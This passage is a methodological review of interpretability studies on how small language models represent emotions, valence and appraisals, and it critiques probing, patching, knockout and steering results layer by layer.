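| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |

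The scores fall by 4.6 to 6.6 per cent in the two 1B models and by 1.1 to 1.9 per cent in the larger ones. In Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning, the margin of error for the fall includes zero. The paper gives chance as 12.5 per cent, which is right for accuracy with eight labels, but chance for AUROC is 0.5. All the scores are far above both figures.

AUROC can make a sizeable problem look small. If the eight-way figure is the usual average of each emotion against the rest, 0.933 means that about 6 of the 84 vignettes on other emotions score higher on the grief scale than a typical grief vignette, compared with about 1 at 0.989.

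The transfer results suggest that the models represent the two kinds of text in similar ways. A probe trained only on texts with emotion words could still classify the vignettes fairly well, particularly in the larger models. Transfer worked better in the other direction, which Keeman takes as a sign that texts without emotion words produce a purer emotion signal. But texts with emotion words may just be easier to classify, since probes trained and tested on them score almost perfectly.

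The two sets of texts also differ in more than their emotion words. Texts in crowd-enVENT average about 20 words and are mostly in the first person, whereas the vignettes average 116 words and are in the third person. Crowd-enVENT has no label for anticipation, the milder form of vigilance, so ten of the 80 texts must have a label that their writers didn't give them. To isolate the effect of emotion words, one could add a sentence such as "She was devastated" to each vignette and measure how much the probes improve.

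### One process or two

Keeman infers two separable mechanisms from the gap between the two tasks. The first, which he calls affect reception, detects early in the network that something emotionally significant has happened. The second, emotion categorisation, identifies the emotion later in the network and relies partly on emotion words.

A single mechanism could explain these results. Telling an emptied college fund from a healthy one is easier than telling rage from loathing, whatever the method. If a model had one representation in which rage and loathing lay close together and routine events lay far from both, a probe would detect emotion earlier and more accurately than it would identify which emotion was present. Emotion words would then help mainly with identification, because detection has almost no errors left to correct.

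Other evidence confirms that naming is harder but does not confirm the split. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compares how well models recognize apparent and hidden emotions in Chinese. GPT-5 scored 66.94 for apparent emotions and 57.60 for hidden ones, and Claude scored 66.95 and 48.16. In one scene, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models recognized a negative emotion but chose "grievance" instead of "aversion/dissatisfaction". However, hidden emotions differ from emotions in text without emotion words, because the colleague is holding back a feeling, while the father with the empty bank statement just doesn't describe his.

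In the follow-up, Keeman reports a similar pattern for a small classifier trained to recognise emotions in Reddit comments. It gave the vignettes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, against 0.24 for the neutral texts, but identified the right emotion in only 5.2 per cent of the vignettes, below the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing among seven labels. Since the vignettes' average probability of being "neutral" was 0.56, the classifier probably gave many of them that label. That would explain the below-chance score and mean that the classifier often failed to detect any emotion.

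Disabling detection and categorisation separately would give better evidence that they are two mechanisms. If researchers removed the direction that separates emotional from neutral texts and the model could still tell rage from grief, categorisation would not depend on detection. Keido Labs, where Keeman works, lists an ongoing study that finds the two lie along perpendicular directions. The lab also plans to release a version of Gemma with detection suppressed, which researchers could use for this test.

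### The patches with a 100 per cent success rate

Keeman bases his causal argument for two mechanisms on patching. He copied hidden states at the colon from runs on texts with emotion words into runs on vignettes without them. When the text and the vignette had the same emotion, the patch succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases in each of the three models he tabulates. When the emotions differed, such as when he patched from a rage text into a grief vignette, it succeeded every time.

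Keeman concludes that the patch carries a general signal that the content is emotionally significant, not rage specifically, and that this signal helps the model read the grief vignette correctly. If so, the patched model should answer "grief".

But the paper defines success as a shift of the prediction towards the source's emotion, so 100 per cent means that the prediction always moved towards rage, as we would expect if the patch carried rage, or the word "rage". Tak and colleagues read their own patches this way too. The depth of the patches favours this reading. In Llama 3 8B Instruct the best layer was 26 of 32, and a hidden state copied that late probably already determines much of the answer.

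The definition may also explain why patches between texts with the same emotion seemed to work less well. If the model already answers "grief" for the grief vignette, a patch from another grief text can do little to move the answer further. The difference is tiny in any case. There were 17 pairs with different emotions and 8 with the same emotion, and the 87.5 per cent success rate for the same-emotion pairs is seven out of eight.

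Keeman may have scored these patches differently from the stated definition. A count of how many patched runs ended on the source's emotion, the vignette's emotion or a third one would settle the question. Without that count, the patches support only the weaker conclusion that hidden states from texts with emotion words can affect the answer in runs on texts without them.

### How model size changes the effect of a knockout

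Keeman also set the output of one attention or feed-forward sublayer at a time to zero. He called a layer critical if this lowered accuracy by more than 20 per cent. The table gives the number of critical layers with and without emotion words in the text:

| Model | Layers | Attention, with → without | Feed-forward, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2 → 7 | 3 → 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 16 | 1 → 12 | 4 → 14 |
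| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 0 → 1 | 4 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 42 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The paper's text gives 13 critical attention layers, not 12, for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on inputs without emotion words, but the contrast is the same. Removing attention at layer 9 in this model lowered accuracy by 91.7 per cent on inputs without emotion words and by 52.5 per cent on inputs with them. Replacing outputs with noise instead of zeros gave higher counts of critical layers but the same pattern.

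Keeman's explanation is that emotion words offer a shortcut, while a small model uses nearly its whole depth to work out a situation. That is plausible, but the counts also depend on how far the answer led the next label before any layer was removed. Suppose "grief" leads by 5 points when the text contains "devastated" and by 1 point when it doesn't, and a given layer contributes 1.5 points to the lead in both cases. Removing the layer changes only the second answer, so the layer counts as critical only for the text without emotion words, even though it contributed equally to both. If many layers make such contributions, the number of critical layers can rise steeply without any change in how the model processes the text.

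Low starting accuracy would make this worse. If a model got only 12 of the 96 vignettes right before the knockout, losing three would be a fall of 25 per cent. The paper reports the falls but not the starting accuracies. Measuring the change in the correct label's lead, instead of counting changed answers, would avoid both problems.

The larger models matter more for the claim that emotion inference is localised. None of them has a critical attention layer for texts with emotion words, so the 1B model's dependence on a single layer shouldn't be generalised to all language models.

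Emotion inference could still be localised in the middle of a large model if several neighbouring layers share the work, so that the model can do without any one of them. Removing one layer at a time cannot distinguish this from processing spread over the whole network. It also removes a smaller share of a deeper model, since one layer is 6 per cent of Llama 3.2 1B but only 2 per cent of Gemma 2 9B. Removing two or three neighbouring layers of Gemma at once would be a fairer comparison with removing one layer of Llama.

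The few critical layers left in the larger models are almost all feed-forward. Keeman suggests that emotion processing moves from attention to the feed-forward sublayers as models grow. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only one 8B and one 9B model, each in two versions, and none of them has more than four critical layers of either kind.

### Where the answer position looks

Tak and colleagues reported that attention favored emotionally important words, but Keeman did not find this preference in any of the six models he tested. In those models, the final colon attended most to the start-of-text marker, punctuation and the labels of the solved examples. He describes this pattern as identical for both sets of texts, and concludes that the two sets differ in what the model's hidden states contain, not in where the model attends.

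One of his own figures complicates this by showing that attention to emotion words differs between the two sets in the middle and later layers (layers 6 to 12 in the 1B model). Emotion words could receive extra attention in those layers and still rank too low overall to appear among the most attended tokens.

The attention ranking is also a poor guide to where the model gets its information. The start marker and the labels of the solved examples come before the description, so nothing at those positions can depend on the urn or the empty bank account. Information about the situation must reach the colon from the description itself or from tokens after it, such as a full stop that has stored a summary. The knockouts support this, because removing attention at layer 9 did the most damage when the text had no emotion words.

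Some of the words that Tak and colleagues list, such as "pregnant" and "spider", describe situations and name no emotion, so a model that attends to them is not responding only to words like "devastated". It could still be relying on the emotion each word usually suggests. To rule that out, researchers would need pairs of texts that use the same words but imply different emotions through the surrounding events alone, such as one in which a woman would be relieved to be pregnant and one in which she would be terrified.

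## Whether good and bad news are processed at different depths

Psychologists use "valence" to mean whether an event is good or bad for somebody, which is simpler to judge than whether it evokes relief or terror. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) reports that small language models process bad news in the early layers and good news in the middle or later ones. That would be surprising if models place positive and negative sentiment on a single axis, as Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), because we would expect both kinds of news to appear at about the same depth.

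Good and bad news may really be processed at different depths. But Venkatesh's description of the method is also consistent with both peaking at the same layer and the scoring rule creating the apparent difference.

### One neutral baseline for both kinds of news

Venkatesh wrote 100 good-news prompts and 100 bad-news prompts about academia, careers and personal life. Each good-news prompt shares a neutral baseline with a bad-news prompt:

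- Good: "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today."
- Bad: "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today."
- Neutral: "I just received an email about my PhD program today."

Testing whether good and bad news are processed at different depths requires the baseline. Tigges and colleagues patched between positive and negative prompts, so each patch added one valence and removed the other.

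The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 3B. Venkatesh measures the tone of the coming reply from the probabilities of its first word:

score = average log p(positive words) − average log p(negative words)

The positive words include "congratulations", "happy" and "wonderful". The negative words are "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry", most of which are neutral acknowledgements. A low score can therefore come from a flat reply as easily as from a sympathetic one.

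Venkatesh patched each prompt's hidden states into the neutral run one layer at a time and recorded how the score changed. The prompt's peak was the layer with the largest effect. Peaks fell at 53 to 66 per cent of depth for good news and at 14 to 27 per cent for bad news.

Good-news and bad-news prompts overlap in where they peak. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen good-news prompt peaks later than a randomly chosen bad-news prompt in 75 to 81 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half. The difference is clear for academic and personal prompts in all three models, but for career prompts in Qwen2.5 3B it is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069), although the main text reports significance in every case.

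Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" are distinctive enough for early layers to detect, whereas recognizing a warm reply requires more context. He also mentions a loose parallel with people, who react faster to threats than to rewards.

### What counts as the maximum

Good news should raise the score and bad news should lower it, so a successful bad-news patch has a negative effect. The paper defines the effect as the change in score and the peak as the layer with the maximum effect, and doesn't say whether Venkatesh took absolute values first. This matters a great deal, as these invented effects in a 16-layer model show:

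| Patched layer | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| 10 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| 14 | +2.7 | −2.7 |

In this example, good and bad news have equal and opposite effects at every layer, and both effects are largest at layer 10. But the highest number in the bad-news column is −0.1, so a signed maximum would put the peak for bad news at layer 2, where patching had the least effect. Good news would then appear to peak at 62 per cent of depth and bad news at 12 per cent, roughly the pattern that Venkatesh reports.

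The evidence is mixed on whether the peak effects are absolute or signed. Venkatesh calls the size of the peak effect a "magnitude", which suggests absolute values. For bad news, larger peak effects also go with more negative changes in the model's output (correlations of −0.49 to −0.68), as we would expect if the peaks were absolute. But the colour scale of the paper's heatmaps runs from large positive effects to "smaller or negative" ones, so at least the plotted effects are signed. A plot of the average signed effect at every layer would settle the question.

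For good news, the peak patching effect and the change in output correlate at only 0.11 to 0.37, which is odd on either reading. Patching the last token at a late enough layer reproduces nearly all of a prompt's effect on the output, so the peak effect should be large whenever the output changes a lot. Venkatesh interprets the low correlations as a sign that the model spreads positive valence over many layers, but they may instead mean that the peak often reflects something other than valence.

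### Which words the patches replace

The paper also doesn't specify how the peak combines the different token positions. The heatmaps show separate patches at each position, so the peak must come from some maximum or average across them. It can't come from patching every position at once, because replacing all the hidden states at any layer would turn the rest of the run into the good-news or bad-news run. Every layer would then have the same effect, and there would be no peak.

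That choice could produce an early peak even with absolute values. In an early layer, copying the state at "rejected" is almost the same as inserting the word into the neutral sentence. By a late layer, the information has moved to later tokens, so patching the last token works better. A prompt may then peak early or late depending on which of two large effects happens to be slightly larger.

The prompts also differ in more than valence. One heatmap compares a neutral sentence about completing a long hiking trail with good news about completing the region's hardest trail. The good news repeats most of the neutral sentence, but the bad news in the same set is about a different subject ("I gained back all the weight I had lost over six months"). Patches from this bad-news prompt therefore change the topic as well as the valence, and the change of topic alone could produce large early effects.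 The paper shows only a few of its prompts, so it is hard to tell how common such sets are.

This example doesn't fit well with the idea that the model quickly detects distinctive bad words, since weight gain is bad news mainly because of the situation. Another bad-news prompt reports that a biopsy "came back positive". If early layers respond to such words, prompts like these should peak later than prompts with "rejected" or "failed". Venkatesh could check this with the existing data.

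### What the flip test adds

To rule out that the models respond only to the topic, Venkatesh counts how often a pair of prompts "flips". A pair flips if the good news raises the model's output score above the neutral baseline and the bad news lowers it. No patching is involved. A flip just means that the model got both signs right, and the paper already reports how often it got each one right:

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
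|---|---|---|---|
| Good news raises the score | 79% | 92% | 89% |
| Bad news lowers the score | 88% | 86% | 95% |
| Product of the two | 69.5% | 79.1% | 84.6% |
| Lowest and highest possible flip rate | 67–79% | 78–86% | 84–89% |
| Reported flip rate | 69% | 80% | 85% |

The flip rates are almost exactly what we would expect if the two successes were independent, so the test adds practically nothing. The same is true of Venkatesh's earlier blog post, *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, which used 50 pairs and two models. Multiplying the two success rates for each model gives 72 and 85 per cent, and the reported flip rates are 70 and 84 per cent.

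Venkatesh compares the rates with a chance level of 50 per cent, but the correct level is 25 per cent, because that is how often a pair would flip if both signs were random. The models clearly respond to the difference between good and bad news. But the test can't distinguish understanding the outcome from reacting to single words, because a model that had learned only that "accepted" is a good word and "rejected" a bad one would pass easily.

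### Steering with good and bad news

Venkatesh also averaged the difference in activations between the news prompts and their neutral baselines at the last token, using the typical peak layer for each kind of news. This gave one direction for good news and one for bad. He then added these directions to the model's activations on 50 neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book.

Adding the good-news direction at a strength of 10 raised the score for every prompt in Llama and Qwen2.5 1.5B and for 92 per cent of prompts in Qwen2.5 3B. Subtracting it lowered the score for 70 to 84 per cent of prompts.

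The bad-news direction had a weak, flat effect in both Qwen models. In Llama, the response was "strongly inverted", according to a figure caption. This could mean that the score rose when it should have fallen, or that it moved in the opposite direction to the good-news line, as it should. The paper gives no numbers for this response.

We would expect weak steering if the early "peak" for bad news were an artefact of the signed maximum, but weak steering doesn't prove that it is. At 14 to 27 per cent of depth, the last token may not yet have received much information about "rejected", even if early layers are already processing the bad news at the word itself. The average difference at the last token could then be mostly noise, and Venkatesh rescales this difference to the same length as any other direction before adding it.

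### Positive words first, negative words last

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, approaches the question through words. The study covers six Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. It takes the emotion vector v for each emotion, built from stories as in the work on Claude, and passes it through the model's final scoring step:

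s = Wᵀ((1 + w) ⊙ v / √(mean(v²) + ε))

Here W is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, w holds the weights of the final normalisation, ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number, and ε is a tiny constant. The result is a score for each of 256,000 tokens. Hollowell ranks the emotion's own name among them, so a low rank number for "happy" means that the "happy" vector points towards the word "happy". For a random direction, the rank would be around 128,000.

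The analysis covers 50 positive and 87 negative emotion words. Their median ranks were:

| | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, 2B and 9B models | 1,000 to 1,900 | 6,700 to 11,300 |
| Final layer, all six models | 18 to 42 | 13 to 25 |

In the 27B models, neither positive nor negative words ranked in the top 10,000 until about halfway through the layers. Positive words reached the top 10,000 at layer 21 or 22 of 46, and negative words at layer 23.

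At first, this seems to be the reverse of Venkatesh's order. Word frequency doesn't explain the early lead of positive words in the four smaller models, because they still led when Hollowell compared words of similar frequency. In the same comparison, negative words still led late in all six models, but that lead was statistically significant in only three.

The list of emotions might explain part of the early lead. Most of the rated emotions are negative, so the average that Hollowell subtracts from every vector probably leans negative. Subtracting it may remove more of what distinguishes sad stories than of what distinguishes happy ones. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of positive and negative emotions would test this.

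Hollowell measures when a vector lines up with its name, but doesn't intervene in the model. A state could strongly affect the reply to bad news without pointing towards the word "disappointed". Hollowell also distinguishes alignment from causal effect, and leaves the latter to patching.

### Valence that seems to disappear

Van der Ben and colleagues looked at the arrangement of the emotion vectors instead. At each layer they found the first principal component, the axis along which the 171 vectors differ most, and correlated the emotions' positions on it with human ratings of valence. They did this with two sets of 1,539 stories, one written by each of the models they studied:

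| | Early layers | Middle layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.20 to 0.59 (layer 3) | 0.75 to 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.01 to 0.19 (layer 18) |
| Apertus-8B | 0.02 to 0.09 (layer 3) | 0.04 to 0.10 (layer 16) | 0.72 to 0.75 (layer 23) |

In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation falls from about 0.8 to 0.14 or less between layers 16 and 17. Van der Ben and colleagues don't think the model loses its distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions there. The overall pattern of similarities between the vectors stays much the same across this drop.

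A principal component can stop correlating with valence even when the valence information is intact. Suppose valence accounts for 30 per cent of the variation between emotion vectors, and some other property, such as how much dialogue the stories contain, accounts for 20 per cent. The first component will mostly follow valence. If the next layer doubles the size of the other property and leaves the valence signal unchanged, the first component will mostly follow that property instead, and its correlation with valence will collapse.

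Something similar may hide valence in the early layers of Apertus. On the stories written by Gemma, its correlation with valence is 0.37 at layer 1, then drops to 0.09 and barely changes for the next dozen layers. This suggests that one large component unrelated to valence enters at layer 2 and passes through the residual stream almost unchanged. Hollowell removed similar components, the directions that dominate neutral text, from vectors built from the token embeddings alone. In the 2B and 9B models, this raised the vectors' correlation with valence from between 0.03 and 0.07 to about 0.5.

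So "absent until mid-depth" describes the first component in Apertus better than valence. These correlations also can't show whether good or bad news is processed earlier, because they measure a single axis from bad to good.

### Why the three measures can disagree

Three measurements can each give a different depth and all be correct. In an early layer, the hidden state for the word "rejected" may already contain the information that later layers use to write a sympathetic reply, so patching it changes the output. Projecting the same state onto the vocabulary may not yield an emotion word, because later layers have yet to convert it into a form that the final scoring step can use. Across many texts, the largest difference at that layer may be in length or style, so the first principal component misses the valence.

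In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) found a gap of this kind within one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The model chose a number in a points game where one option came with pain or pleasure. A probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first layer, as expected when the prompts contain those words. But steering along the difference between them changed the choice most at the attention output of layer 14. The study examined only the first 16 of 42 layers, so the strongest effect could be in a later layer.

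The studies by Venkatesh, Hollowell, and van der Ben and colleagues have no model in common, so some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences between models. They support the claims that information about valence is available very early, at least from the words, and that the depth at which it stands out depends on the model and the measure. They don't establish that bad news is processed before good news.

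Prompts that differ in a single word would give that claim a fairer test. "My application was accepted", "My application was rejected" and "My application was received" have the same structure, so a patch at the last word would swap activations between matching positions. If the absolute effect of "rejected" still peaked at a much earlier layer than that of "accepted", at the same token positions and over many such sets, the asymmetry would be hard to dismiss.

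## How appraisals are read and altered inside a model

Anger and guilt both follow bad events, so telling them apart requires a judgment about blame as well as valence. Tak and colleagues looked for such judgments in Llama 3.2 1B. They trained probes to predict the writers' appraisal ratings from the model's hidden states and turned each probe into a direction. They added that direction to the hidden state to see whether the emotion label changed as appraisal theory predicts.

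### Blame and goals in the corpus

Of the 21 appraisals that the writers of crowd-enVENT rated, three concern responsibility for the event (the writer's own, other people's, or that of chance and circumstances) and three concern control over it. Two more concern goals. Goal relevance means that the writer expected important consequences, and goal support means that they expected positive ones. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 5, with pleasantness for comparison:

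| Appraisal | Anger | Guilt | Sadness | Joy | Pride | Tested in Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | probed |
| Others' responsibility | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 | probed and altered |
| Situational responsibility | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | no |
| Own control | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 | no |
| Others' control | 4.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 | no |
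| Situational control | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | no |
| Goal relevance | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | no |
| Goal support | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | no |
| Pleasantness | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | probed and altered |

Tak and colleagues call own responsibility "self-agency" and others' responsibility "other-agency". They also probed unpleasantness, suddenness and predictability, and altered predictability.

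The paper opens with the example that raising self-agency should turn sadness into guilt, and Tak presents this as a result in his summary of the work. But the paper's interventions lower other-agency instead. This is a poor substitute because guilt and sadness differ by 2.1 points in own responsibility and by only 0.4 in others' responsibility. For example, nobody else is to blame when a dog dies of old age (sadness) or escapes through a gate its owner left open (guilt).

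The summary also mentions goals, but the paper gives no results for them. Goals do seem to affect models' answers. *CAREBench* (2026) changed appraisals from outside the model and compared the resulting shifts in the model's emotion ratings with the shifts in human ratings. The two agreed best when the changed appraisal was an event's relevance or its fit with the person's goals. In crowd-enVENT, though, goal relevance barely distinguishes the five emotions in the table, and goal support rises and falls with pleasantness, so a probe for goal support might mostly detect pleasantness.

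Tak and colleagues also didn't probe for fairness. In *Do Machines Think Emotionally?*, Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues (2025) had seven models name the emotion in 308 short scenarios and answer 16 appraisal questions about each. In the models' written ratings, unfairness predicted anger better than unpleasantness did, and high self-responsibility predicted guilt. Written ratings don't show what a hidden state contains, but Tak and colleagues could have probed for two related ratings in crowd-enVENT, which cover breaches of social norms and clashes with the writer's own ideals.

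### Reading an appraisal from the hidden state

The probe for an appraisal is a linear regression on the hidden state x at the final colon:

r̂ = vᵀx + b

Here r̂ is the predicted rating and v holds 2,048 weights. Tak and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each appraisal at each layer and scored each one on unseen texts with R², the share of the variation in ratings that the probe accounts for. An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average rating, and 1 means it predicts every rating exactly.

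All six appraisals were hard to read in the early layers, and none became noticeably easier to read after layer 10. Emotion labels also stopped getting easier to read at that layer, so the results don't show whether the model computes appraisals or emotions first.

A probe can also achieve a good R² when the model has no separate representation of the appraisal. A probe that detected only which emotion label the model was about to give could predict a pleasantness of 4.7 for "joy" and 1.2 for "anger", and it would usually be close. Keeping only the correctly labelled texts makes this easy. Scoring the probe within one emotion would be a better test. Among the anger texts, for example, it should predict more other-agency for a colleague's insult than for a broken printer.

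The weights v can also serve as a direction for the appraisal. Tak and colleagues compared it with the direction for each emotion, which is the matching column w of the emotion probe, by cosine similarity:

sim(v, w) = vᵀw / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The similarities followed appraisal theory. For example, joy and pride were on the pleasant side. The similarities were strongest in the early layers, began to weaken around layer 10 and were near zero in the last layer.

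### Separating one appraisal from the others

Appraisals overlap. Events that somebody else caused are often unpleasant as well, so the other-agency vector may contain some unpleasantness, and adding it could produce "anger" for the wrong reason. Tak and colleagues therefore removed from each vector whatever it shares with the other appraisal vectors:

z = (I − P)v, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The columns of V are the other appraisal vectors. Multiplying v by P gives the part of v that is a linear combination of those columns, and z is the rest. The researchers then rescaled z to length 1 and steered along it, using a positive strength β to raise the appraisal and a negative β to lower it.

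In a two-dimensional example, v = (1, 1) and the only other appraisal vector is u = (1, 0). P keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, so Pv = (1, 0) and z = (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). If the hidden state is (3, 3) and β is 2, the new state is (3, 5). The reading for u stays at 3, while the reading for v rises from 6 to 8. A step of the same length along v would have given roughly (4.4, 4.4) and raised the reading for u as well.

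The intervention generally leaves the other probes' readings unchanged and raises the appraisal's own reading by β‖z‖ rating points. Tak and colleagues used strengths of 1, 2 and 4 but don't report ‖z‖, so it is unclear how large these changes are on the writers' scale. A change of more than 4 points would be larger than any difference between two real ratings.

The removal step can go wrong when two appraisals are near opposites. Suppose the vector for pleasantness is (1, 0.2) and the one for unpleasantness is (−1, 0.2). Removing unpleasantness from pleasantness leaves about (0.08, 0.38), which has lost nearly all of the contrast between good and bad. Dividing by ‖z‖ then scales this small remainder up to unit length. Tak and colleagues describe V as containing all the other appraisal vectors but don't list them, so it is unclear whether they removed unpleasantness from pleasantness. The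 step also doesn't remove what an appraisal vector shares with the emotion vectors, which matters for whether the model uses appraisals as steps towards an emotion.

This method is steering, not patching in the strict sense, because it adds the same constructed vector to every text. That lets it target a single appraisal, but nothing ties the size of the change to real text. An experimenter could combine the advantages of both by copying only the component along z from a source run with hidden state x′:

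x ← x + (ẑᵀ(x′ − x))ẑ, where ẑ = z/‖z‖

The size of the change would then come from a real text. For example, one could take the level of other-agency (how far someone else is responsible) from a description of an insult and use it for a description of a broken printer.

### The changes at layer 9

Llama 3.2 1B labelled 2,740 descriptions correctly, including 459 for anger, 406 for fear, 306 for pride, 188 for joy, 162 for sadness, 140 for guilt and only 6 for shame. These are the starting counts for the interventions. Tak and colleagues plot the counts after each intervention without printing them, but they describe these changes at layer 9:

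| Pleasantness | Other-agency | Labels that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | – | Joy and pride |
| Lowered | – | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| – | Raised | Anger |
| – | Lowered | Guilt |
| Raised | Raised | Joy |
| Raised | Lowered | Pride, with no joy left |
| Lowered | Raised | Anger |
| Lowered | Lowered | Guilt and fear, with no anger left |

For the combined interventions, the researchers added or subtracted the two appraisal vectors, removed what the result shared with the appraisals they wanted to keep fixed, and scaled it to the chosen strength.

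According to the appendix, pride replaced joy when the researchers raised pleasantness and lowered other-agency. The main text describes this only as combining pleasantness with other-agency, without mentioning that they lowered other-agency. It therefore seems to conflict with a figure caption, which reports that pleasant other-agency promoted joy. The appendix's version also makes more sense, since people usually feel proud of what they did themselves.

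In another combination, lowering predictability along with raising pleasantness replaced pride with surprise. When the researchers lowered both, fear gained relative to anger.

Opposite changes had different effects, which is good evidence that the directions matter. If any disturbance pushed the model towards a default answer such as "anger", both raising and lowering other-agency should have produced that answer. However, Tak and colleagues don't report testing random directions of the same length, which would show how much an arbitrary change of that size shifts the labels.

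The intervention separates joy from pride more sharply than the writers' ratings do. On average, the writers rated others' responsibility at 3.2 for joy and 3.1 for pride, and their ratings of own responsibility were just as close. Yet the intervention eliminated one label in favour of the other. This may be because the filter kept mostly typical cases, such as births for joy and achievements for pride, in which the two emotions differ more. The model may also associate pride with one's own achievements more strongly than the writers did. In Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 scores, pride is far above happiness on own responsibility (0.81 against 0.09).

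The results also depend on which labels the model tends to give. The model answered "shame" for only 11 of the corpus's 6,600 descriptions before any intervention, and it labelled 100 of the 275 shame texts "guilt". The gain in guilt from lowering other-agency may therefore include cases that a better model would label "shame", since the writers rated their own responsibility about as high for shame (4.0) as for guilt (4.1). Similarly, the model answered "fear" 1,031 times and "sadness" 206 times, which may be why fear gained when both appraisals fell, even though the writers rated others' responsibility about the same for fear (2.9) and sadness (2.8).

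Tak and colleagues compared only the scores of the 13 labels, so their test can't detect damage to the model's other abilities. Such damage can be severe. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced incoherent text full of garbled profanity. Three raters who didn't know which texts were which agreed that the tone had shifted as intended, so the angry text could pass a test that looked only at labels. Tak and colleagues write that altering appraisals changes the emotional framing without affecting factual content or grammar, but one-word answers can't show this. They recommend running standard language benchmarks after such interventions.

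### Why the early and late layers respond differently

Interventions in layers 9 to 11, roughly where patching attention also works best, changed the labels in psychologically plausible ways. In earlier layers, strong interventions changed the labels in ways that made no sense. For example, raising pleasantness made joy and pride less common. In the late layers, interventions of the same strength had much less effect.

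Tak and colleagues give two explanations for why changes to the early layers failed. In the main text, they propose that the middle layers overwrite any earlier change. In the appendix, they suggest that the model hasn't yet formed a linear representation of the appraisals. The results fit the second explanation better. If the middle layers had overwritten the change, the labels should have stayed the same, but they shifted in the wrong direction. A poor estimate of the pleasantness direction could cause that, but so could a change large enough to disrupt the model in some unrelated way.

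For the late layers, they point to the near-zero similarity between appraisal and emotion vectors. Adding an appraisal direction changes the reading of an emotion probe by

β · wᵀz/‖z‖

which is zero when w and z are perpendicular. With few layers left, the model also has little opportunity to turn a change in pleasantness into a different label.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Tak and colleagues added the emotion vectors themselves to three consecutive layers at a time. This had little effect in the early layers but worked much better after layer 9, especially at high strengths. The late hidden states therefore still respond to steering, but not along the appraisal directions.

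### Strong alignment where appraisals are hard to read

It is puzzling that appraisal and emotion vectors are most similar in the early layers, where the probes read appraisals worst. Tak and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that appraisals provide a foundation for the model's representation of emotions and separate from them later. But cosine similarity doesn't measure how well either probe works, and two poor probes can have very similar weights.

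Suppose the hidden states xᵢ were pure noise, unrelated to the texts. Let rᵢ be the pleasantness rating of text i and yᵢ its joy label (1 or 0), each with its average subtracted. The simplest linear probes add up the hidden states in proportion to these values:

v = Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ and w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

In 2,048 dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so the products between different texts nearly cancel. That leaves

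sim(v, w) ≈ Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ / √(Σᵢ rᵢ² · Σᵢ yᵢ²)

The right-hand side is the correlation between the ratings and the labels. The writers rated joyful events as pleasant, so the pleasantness vector would point towards joy and away from anger even if the hidden states contained no information about either emotion.

A non-linear probe can already read a good deal about the emotion from real early layers, so they aren't pure noise. They may also contain a weak signal for good and bad words that both linear probes detect. With or without this signal, the two probes could have similar weights even if the model has no structure linking appraisals to emotions. This would also explain how raising pleasantness could reduce joy in the layers where the two vectors are most similar.

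To test how much of the similarity comes from the ratings and labels alone, researchers could keep each text's ratings and emotion label together, pair them with the hidden state of another text chosen at random, and retrain the probes. If the vectors were still about as similar, the early alignment would be little evidence about the model.

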